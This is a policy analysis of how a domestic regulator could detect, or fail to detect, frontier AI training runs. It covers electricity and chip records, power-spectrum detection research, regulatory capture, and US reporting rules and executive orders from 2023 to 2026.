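# Why a domestic regulator might miss frontier AI training: capacity, capture and willingness

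## What a domestic regulator can see, and where detection can fail

Developers train large AI models by using many thousands of specialised chips to process an enormous amount of text, code and images, gradually adjusting the numbers inside the model until it predicts the data well. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the most capable level of its time. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Several governments have attached duties to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, called a compute threshold.

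Such duties matter only if some public body learns that a run is under way or has finished. The obvious candidate is a domestic regulator, meaning any authority with legal power over a developer, a data centre or a utility on its own territory. It can look for the largest training runs without spying, because its state issues building permits, oversees electricity companies and can demand company records. It may still miss them if the agency lacks people who understand the records, or has come to serve the industry it oversees. Ministers may also not want to burden a national champion, a company whose success they treat as a national interest. And the rules may rely on self-reporting, so that the regulator learns of a run only from the firm that carries it out.

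### What a training run leaves behind

To build a data centre, a developer or its landlord buys land, applies for building permits and asks the local utility for a grid connection. American data centres normally also need air-quality permits, because their diesel backup generators pollute. The applications often contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, according to *Methodology*, the guide to a public database of AI data centres run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Local authorities may also require water permits. Once the site is running, the utility meters its electricity every day.

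Chip purchases leave a separate record of orders, invoices and deliveries. If the developer rents chips instead, the cloud provider has records of their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the data that providers already collect for billing and fraud detection: the type of chip, the chip-hours consumed, the layout of the network between chips, and the power draw. Ansari rates this source as usable today, but notes that each provider sees only its own customers and no privately owned machines.

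*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the workforce as a separate source of evidence, through whistleblower programmes and interviews. Neither method needs new technology, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a concealed run and how loyal they are, which nobody can know in advance.

Most of these are records held by a utility, chip seller or cloud provider, so they don't depend on the developer's candour. Existing policy makes little use of them. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical means of checking the figures or confirming that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

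### Why a large site is hard to miss

Few organisations can afford this kind of computation. Five large cloud companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to an April 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The buildings are also huge. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (version of 6 November 2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power capacity for computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

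Outsiders can find AI data centres using news reports and satellite images. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of power. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a commercial equivalent that the analysis firm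 SemiAnalysis sells to companies.

A state with the power to demand documents can probably track gigawatt campuses at least as well as a small research group using satellite images and county websites. But public tracking misses a lot of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no visible fans, and some local governments don't put permits online.

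These gaps should matter less to a regulator than to outsiders, because utilities can identify their largest customers without satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers the harder case of a state hiding data centres from other states, and recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. The chip supply chain is narrow, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A domestic regulator could track chips more easily, because it can ask the sellers.

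### Seeing a site without knowing what runs in it

Baker and colleagues split the problem of undeclared computing into two checks: that nobody has hidden data centres, and that the use of known ones is accounted for. Permits and satellites help find hidden data centres but do very little to account for how known ones are used.

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that American rules have used as a threshold, on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Then

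10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

Spread over 100 days, that is about 29,000 chips. With 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the server and network, the run draws about 40 MW, some 4% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The same assumptions give the following for larger runs:

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips for 100 days | Power | Share of a 946 MW site |
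|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 4% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW | 21% |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 405 MW | 43% |

The inputs are debatable, but not by enough to change the picture. The figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ is about 40% of the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also assumes that developers get 40% of the theoretical maximum. Epoch AI's researchers believe that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double the peak; at the same 40%, the run would need half the chips and about 20 MW. In the other direction, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has OpenAI at the end of 2024 with 0.6 gigawatts for the equivalent of 386,000 H100s. That works out at 1.55 kW per chip, and would put the run at 45 MW. As for the number of chips, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s for 90 to 100 days, according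 to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

So a run at the threshold would use only a small share of a large site's power. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 946 MW, that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW, which is many times wider than the run's entire power draw. A developer that put the run in its own 40 MW hall would probably not be listed at all, because the ranking leaves out most sites below roughly 100 MW. The figures also show capacity rather than actual consumption, and Epoch AI often can't establish who is using a site. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, on terms that are often secret.

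Knowing the tenant also wouldn't tell a regulator whether a frontier training run was under way, even if the regulator had all of the tenant's electricity bills. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the 29,000 chips in the example are less than 2% of it. A company with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time. In 2025 OpenAI divided its capacity about equally between research and serving its users, and most of the research half didn't go to final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other work.

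Public estimates of individual models' training compute have also become sparse. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and gives a median projection of around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection covers only publicly announced models, so it excludes any that a company has trained and uses internally without disclosing them. Developers often don't disclose compute even for announced models, and the dataset had a figure for 44 of 70 notable base models released in 2023. Where disclosure was too poor for a direct calculation, Epoch AI's researchers have inferred training compute from benchmark scores, but this method can't be used before a model is released.

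In July 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's public record was still that of Grok 4, a year-old model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether the largest runs stopped growing while developers used their chips for experiments, or whether the runs kept growing but the developers of closed models, who publish neither the model nor the details of its training, stopped releasing enough information to estimate their size.

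### Detecting training from the power meter

A regulator that knows a data centre exists could try to work out what it is used for from moment-to-moment changes in its power draw. Researchers have disagreed about whether this could work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that telling workloads apart this way was probably difficult, at least against a hostile state. Ansari noted in April 2026 that a high, steady load could equally come from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of power-based detection. In October 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) estimated that rate using simulation.

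Their method relies on the regular power cycle of training. In each iteration, all the chips calculate at once, then pause to exchange results, and power draw falls by roughly 30% during the pause. The cycle repeats about once a second, which adds a narrow peak to the frequency spectrum of the facility's power. Serving users produces no such shared cycle, because requests come and go at every step. The peak drifts because each iteration lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so one overheating machine or congested link changes the timing of the whole run. To follow the peak, the researchers borrowed a tracking algorithm from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, which searches for the best slowly moving line through the spectrum over time.

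The simulated data centre ran one large job that took nine-tenths of the AI workload's peak power, alongside four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short further training of an existing model). The large job was a training run in half of the five-minute traces and served users in the other half. With the alarm threshold set at a 1% false-alarm rate and an operator who made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected every large training run when the tempo drifted little, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency started at 98% but fell to 59% as soon as the tempo drifted slightly.

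The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is modest by laboratory standards. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter has no filter against fast fluctuations. With a sharp filter, the method needs about 3.4. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds it was no better than chance.

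Utilities don't usually record power use this often. A billing meter for a large customer typically stores energy use in blocks of 15 minutes, half an hour or an hour. A 15-minute block averages over about 900 training iterations, which shrinks a once-a-second swing to less than 0.04% of its original size and leaves one reading where the method needs 1,800. An analyst can't recover the rhythm from the stored data, only the level of consumption over the day, which is ambiguous in the ways Ansari describes. Installing a suitable meter isn't difficult engineering (Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping one on to an input cable), but someone would have to order it before the training run.

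The 96% figure warrants caution. All the data are synthetic. The training part of the simulation rests on published measurements, but its creators could not test it quantitatively because companies keep facility-scale power data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the other part, which simulates the power pattern of serving users, without measured traces to check it against. The large job's nine-tenths share is also far above the 4% in the worked example. To approximate the simulated conditions at a gigawatt campus, a regulator would presumably have to meter individual buildings or rows of servers.

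A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window also means about three false alarms a day at a facility that isn't training a model, so the regulator would have to combine many windows before inspecting a site. Some false alarms would persist even then, because the method detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it. Bulk evaluation of a finished model can produce one, and so can a pool of servers that only processes incoming prompts. A positive result also doesn't show the size of the run, which determines a company's legal duties. A company that may lawfully train small models would set off the same detector.

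### Four steps, and how they fail together

As the power meter shows, a physical trace is only the start of detection. Somebody has to record the trace, and the regulator has to be able to obtain the record, by law and in practice. Someone at the agency, or working for it, has to be able to interpret the record. The agency then has to act by questioning the developer, inspecting, or opening a case. With a billing meter, detection fails at the recording step. Cloud providers do record chip-hours, but those records are difficult for the regulator to obtain.

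Modest failures multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds four times out of five:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

An agency that is fairly good at every step would then miss more runs than it finds. If its chance of success at each step were 90% instead, it would catch about 66% of runs. To catch 90% of runs, it would need a chance above 97% at every step.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful here because one political cause can weaken several at once. A government keen to protect its leading developer might decline to require new meters, narrow the agency's right to demand records, leave technical posts empty and discourage enforcement. Suppose each step works with probability 0.6 in the half of cases that arise under such a government, and always works in the other half. Each step still succeeds 80% of the time on average.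 The overall chance of detection is 0.56, higher than the 0.41 calculated under independence, because the failures are concentrated in the same cases. But 0.56 is an average of 1 and 0.13, and the 0.13 applies to the companies that the government is most reluctant to examine.

Shared causes of failure also make the usual remedy, adding a second data source, less useful. If a regulator had two independent ways to detect a training run, say electricity records and chip sales, each with a 0.56 chance of success, at least one would work 81% of the time. If the same political cause affected both, such as a minister who could weaken either source, the figure would be 62%.

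### Capacity, capture and willingness

Regulatory capacity is the staff, skills, money and equipment an agency has for using its legal powers. A lack of capacity is most obvious at the interpretation step, where an agency may have records of chip-hours but nobody who can convert them to FLOP. It can also keep an agency from obtaining records, since officials won't ask for records they don't know exist.

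Regulatory capture is a stronger charge. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In Stigler's account, a favourable rule is worth a lot to a few firms, so they organise and offer politicians votes and money. The cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that few voters bother to learn about it. The theory is powerful but rather too easy to apply, because almost any decision that pleases an industry can pass for evidence of capture, including decisions that are right on the merits.

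Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. To establish capture, an investigator needs a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. Leniency may fail the public, but it isn't enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that produces rules to keep competitors out, which was Stigler's main concern, from capture that weakens rules, which is the more relevant worry for detecting training runs.

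Information capture can happen without bribes or promises of jobs. Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term fairly narrowly, to mean that companies gain control of an agency's decision by giving it so much technical material that neither its staff nor public-interest groups can keep up. In a wider sense, it means that an agency depends on the industry it regulates for the facts and expertise it uses to make decisions. The wider sense suits AI better, because the problem so far has been too little information rather than too much. A regulator that learns the size of a training run from the developer, and learns how to calculate such sizes from the developer's engineers, is dependent in this way even if everyone involved is honest.

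Willingness is whether officials and their political superiors want to find out, and to act on what they find. It is easy to confuse with capture. Baker and colleagues describe how technology lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China, and how senior legislators of both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals, some of them on the same grounds. That might be capture, but Carpenter and Moss's test requires showing that the lobbying plausibly influenced the legislators, who may already have believed in the race with China. The Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals of its own in the same period, which suggests that rivalry alone can explain much of this reluctance to regulate.

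It is also hard to tell whether a regulator lacks capacity or willingness. A government that would rather not know can leave an agency short of engineers for years, and from outside this looks like an ordinary budget problem. But a shortage of engineers is a poor explanation if the agency receives a usable record with the analysis already done, has the legal power to proceed, and still does nothing.

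## The American duty to report large training runs, 2023 to 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report their largest training runs to the American government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. In June 2026 he invited developers to show the government some of their models before release.

### Two duties, for developers and for owners of clusters

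The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order's reporting section (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. The first applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or had shown an intent to. This is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, or could itself evade human control. These companies had to keep the government informed about current and planned training, the security around it, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster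 to report its location and computing power.

Until Commerce chose other thresholds, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reporting duty also covered computing clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

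Cluster reports could have served as a check on the developers, because a cloud company often owns the machines. But the two thresholds fit together badly. An H100 chip has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cluster threshold works out at

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A developer with 90,000 H100s in one building could finish it in about 32 days without having to report the cluster. The reporting requirement would begin to cover the clusters needed for larger runs, such as one of 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. Even those reports would show only that the machines existed, not what they were used for.

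The order also told Commerce to propose a rule under which American cloud providers would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The government thus wanted a third party to report foreigners' training runs but relied on American companies to report their own.

### What companies filed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and surveys defence-related industries, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the department's deadline. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm note published the same day, reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan at an event held by Stanford's Hoover Institution.

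The bureau later referred in a notice to companies that had completed the survey, but it didn't name them or say how many there were. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so even under a mandatory system the public would have learned very little about who was training what.

The bureau sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. This is a sensible start, but it can't reveal a developer the bureau has never heard of.

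### The proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to turn the survey into a standing duty. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required any American company or person to email the bureau each quarter about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters above the size threshold, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop emailing the bureau.

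The requirement to look six months ahead was probably the design's best feature, because the bureau would normally hear about a run before it began. Runs planned at short notice were a weak point. If a company decided on 16 April to start a 100-day run immediately, its next notification would be due on 15 July, after 90 days of training. Its answers to the bureau's questions might not arrive until mid-August, about three weeks after the run had ended.

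The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster. It no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre, which makes sense if developers can spread a run over several sites, and it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. But it kept the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, so a cluster too small to be reported could still carry out a reportable training run.

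The bureau estimated that the proposed rule would have covered "between zero and 15" companies, all of them well-resourced technology companies. That range is oddly wide, given that the bureau had issued a mandatory survey more than seven months earlier. Confidentiality may explain it, since a precise number could have revealed something about the answers. The bureau also said that its threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, citing public research by Epoch AI rather than its own survey. This was probably right, as the first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's later count is Grok-3, from February 2025.

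The bureau estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work per quarter. This is a trivial amount of labour for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing.

### Whether the bureau could have used the reports

Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would have sent 60 notifications a year, each followed by a round of questions. A small team could read that many, but it would be harder to find people who could judge the answers.

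The bureau's ordinary industrial surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances and export controls. The AI reports would have contained red-team results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, and descriptions of how each company protected its weights. The notice estimates the hours companies would spend on reporting, but not the bureau's staffing for the task.

The proposal also had no way to find a company that should have reported but hadn't. The bureau would rely on each developer to calculate whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations and to email the bureau if it did. The Defense Production Act allows much more, including subpoenas, sworn testimony and the inspection of records and premises.

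Starting with a questionnaire was reasonable. Large companies have lawyers, who would presumably advise against ignoring a mandatory question or answering it falsely. Self-reporting under a legal duty is fairly good evidence about a company that would rather not volunteer the information, though it is weak evidence about one determined to hide a run.

### What remained after January 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. This removed the instruction that the quarterly reports were meant to carry out. By the summer of 2026 the federal government again had no general view of unreleased models. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, warned that a company could develop dangerous capabilities without the government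 knowing. It listed regular reporting among the measures the president could introduce.

The government still seems to have the legal power to require the reports, even though the order has ended. The bureau had relied on the older Executive Order 13603, which delegates the president's powers under the Defense Production Act to government departments. That delegation was still in force in September 2026, when the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) amended it on energy matters unrelated to AI. A president who wanted the reports back could probably instruct Commerce to collect them without a new law, although a company might challenge the use of a defence-supply statute for this purpose. The reports therefore seem to be missing more because of a political choice than a lack of authority.

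### The invitation of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. By then the administration was considering some form of pre-release review. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, and Trump abandoned a draft with a 90-day review in May. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes several abrupt reversals and treats the final order's 30-day period as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions.

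David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter window a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. In the same post, quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he said lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days, not business days. The post shows how much a few weeks' delay mattered to him, but not whether he persuaded Trump to shorten the review.

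On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells several agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

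| | 2023 order and 2024 proposal | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations in training | Classified level of hacking ability |
| Who decides whether a model meets it | The developer, by its own calculation | The Director of the NSA |
| Timing | Up to six months before a run | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| What the government receives | Answers to questions | Access to the model |
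| Large clusters | Owners report location and capacity | No reporting provision |

The new threshold matters as much as the change from a duty to an invitation. A developer can estimate a run's computation before starting it, so a compute threshold lets a regulator learn about training in advance. The 2026 test can't do that, because nobody can measure a model's hacking ability until there is a model to test. It also excludes a huge training run if the resulting model doesn't score highly enough on hacking.

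A clause in the order also provides that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause doesn't mention reporting, and a separate provision leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. A duty to report training runs would be compatible with this text, though the people who wrote it might not welcome one.

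### The administration's case for cooperation

In the order's opening section, Trump attributes America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to the government's refusal to "stifle" it with burdensome regulation. He says that working closely with companies is the way to put the best and most secure technology into use quickly.

This is a fairly strong argument about testing. Companies have the models and many of the people who understand them. The NSA can learn more about a model's hacking abilities from access to the model than from a questionnaire, and a willing company may provide that access in days, while a reluctant one would go to court. Early access also lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool, and a long compulsory review could delay those repairs.

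This argument is much weaker against a duty to report. A quarterly email doesn't delay a release, and the bureau estimated that the paperwork would have taken each company a few hundred hours a year. An opponent could reply that the hours don't matter, because companies fear leaks and expect reporting to lead eventually to licensing. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about the voluntary scheme, which also gathers sensitive details in federal systems. I don't think the order's text settles whether reporting would lead to licensing, which is a political prediction.

 

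The Congressional Research Service notes that this voluntary scheme could miss models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also raises the question of agencies' capacity, since the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources they will have for technical work such as building the test. The administration has since kept to the voluntary approach, most recently in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as a set of company commitments rather than a law.

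### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House announced in early August that its framework for testing AI models was complete. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

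There is good reason to classify the test, since publishing it would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but objects that the order provides no substitute for public scrutiny. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

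Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use, were largely absent from the preview. This resembles Stigler's worry about rules that favour established firms, but it falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The order told agencies to design the framework with developers, and the agencies would have needed the companies' technical knowledge anyway. Outsiders also have neither the draft nor the final text, so they can't tell what the companies' comments changed.

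### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a new model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside hears of it. The America First Policy Institute calls these undisclosed models, and estimates that in early 2026 the best of them were about two months ahead of the best public models. Some of the delay is due to ordinary engineering, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. Meanwhile, the company's researchers can use it to write code and speed up work on the next model.

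The order's access provision mostly misses the period of internal use, because the access window is counted back from a planned release. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it to partners, the government may see the model only in the 30 days before release, even if the company cooperates fully. If the company never plans a release, the window has no start date.

The institute's most striking example is Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The company has never released a model, and the institute concludes that the government cannot see what it is doing. That may be too strong, since chip sellers, landlords and cloud providers would have records of a large training run. But the voluntary framework gives officials no reason to look at those records. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would have had to report any run above 10²⁶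 operations, even if it never intended to sell anything.

The order might narrow the gap by letting developers ask the government to determine whether "model(s) under development" meet the threshold. This could allow officials to test a model as soon as it becomes capable enough, or it could only let a company ask for a ruling shortly before launch, when the model is still technically under development. The order doesn't specify whether the determination involves access or testing, or at what stage it should happen. The framework may have settled these questions, but outsiders can't tell because it is unpublished.

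### Three proposed remedies

The institute's simplest proposal is for the agencies running the framework to adopt the broad reading and ask for access as soon as an internal model matches or exceeds the company's best other model on the classified test. They could do this without a new order. But participation would remain voluntary, so the proposal would help most with companies that already cooperate.

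A stronger option is for the president to require leading companies to submit such models, including those likely to meet the threshold if tested. Agencies would get the model itself as soon as it became important, rather than shortly before release. Companies would probably resist this option the most. The administration would also have to explain how compulsory access differs from the preclearance it has disclaimed. One difference is that a company could submit a model without needing anyone's approval to use it.

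The remaining option is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models. The reports could include test scores, security weaknesses and the computing power used to run the models, and would go to agencies including the NSA, the Treasury and the federal AI testing centre. The president could make reporting mandatory or keep it voluntary. Although the proposal comes from Trump's supporters, this option is the closest to the system he revoked. The main difference is timing, since the 2024 rule covered training before it began and these reports would describe models that already worked.

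The classified test creates a practical problem under all three options, because somebody has to run it on an internal model to find out whether the model qualifies. If the government runs it, the government must already know that the model exists and have access to it. If the company runs it, the company needs the test and staff cleared to see it, and the government is again relying on self-reporting. A compute threshold is a cruder measure of danger, but a company can apply it without a security clearance, and an agency can check the answer against records of chips and electricity.

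### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it would act against a leading American developer. On 12 June 2026, after a demonstration that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it could not provide them to foreign persons, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Commerce allowed access for selected partners on 26 June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, the less capable version that Anthropic offered to the public.

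These details come from the America First Policy Institute, which relied partly on a reportedly leaked letter. The Congressional Research Service separately says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

The episode is evidence against the idea that Washington will never burden a national champion. Anthropic lost the use of its most powerful public models for about two weeks, while Sacks was arguing that every day counted. But Anthropic may be a poor guide to how the government would treat other companies. The Defense Department had already labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label, according to Tom's Hardware. Hostility towards Anthropic could explain why the controls were so severe. Their quick removal after progress on safeguards fits a security motive better, but one case isn't enough to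 tell the two motives apart.

The case is also better evidence of officials' willingness to act on a known problem than of their willingness to look for one. Anthropic had already released the models, and the jailbreak demonstration had shown officials a specific problem. They didn't have to discover an unreported training run, obtain records of it or work out its size. The leaked letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to reports cited by the institute, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, and the controls did not apply to it.

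## The American government's AI testing centre

The Commerce Department, which imposed the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, also runs a small centre that assesses the safety of new AI systems. The centre's staff would be among the few civilian officials likely to understand a developer's records of a training run, if the government ever received them.

The Biden administration founded the centre in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026, after Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes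 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Testing without the power to demand a model

NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 30 September 2026) describes the agency's work in this field as research, testing, standards and the application of good practice, a list that does not include inspecting or punishing companies. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026) reports that leading developers agreed voluntarily under Biden to share details of their models with the new institute. The centre has no power of its own to make a developer hand over a model, disclose the size of a training run, or confirm that a run is happening.

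The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the same department, does have such powers under the Defense Production Act. In principle, the bureau could demand the records and the centre could interpret them. The centre itself can help with detection only by interpreting material that somebody else has obtained.

The centre's recent work with Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses, shows what it can do with a model it has access to. On 28 October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. It is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so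 that developers can't train their models on them.

This is useful knowledge about a finished model, but a chemistry score can't show that a company has trained another model and kept it secret. The project also shows how much the centre relies on outside help. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while the company had the expertise and capacity to build good tests. The centre and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, came twenty months later.

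Voluntary access already limits private testing organisations. Some told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". The government centre has more leverage than a private tester because its department can restrict a company's exports, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result could still decline to take part.

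Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before release. To do this, the centre would need to know about a training run while it was under way, and under a voluntary system it would know only if the developer told it.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If a technical employee costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the full amount would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, or about $10 million every 18 hours.

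Testing is also getting more expensive. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only a model's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An AI agent can reach the right result and still make a serious mistake on the way, so a tester has to examine every step. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would use up 10 to 20% of the centre's annual budget. The National Security Agency presumably already knows of some of these vulnerabilities, which may be one reason for its role in the June 2026 order.

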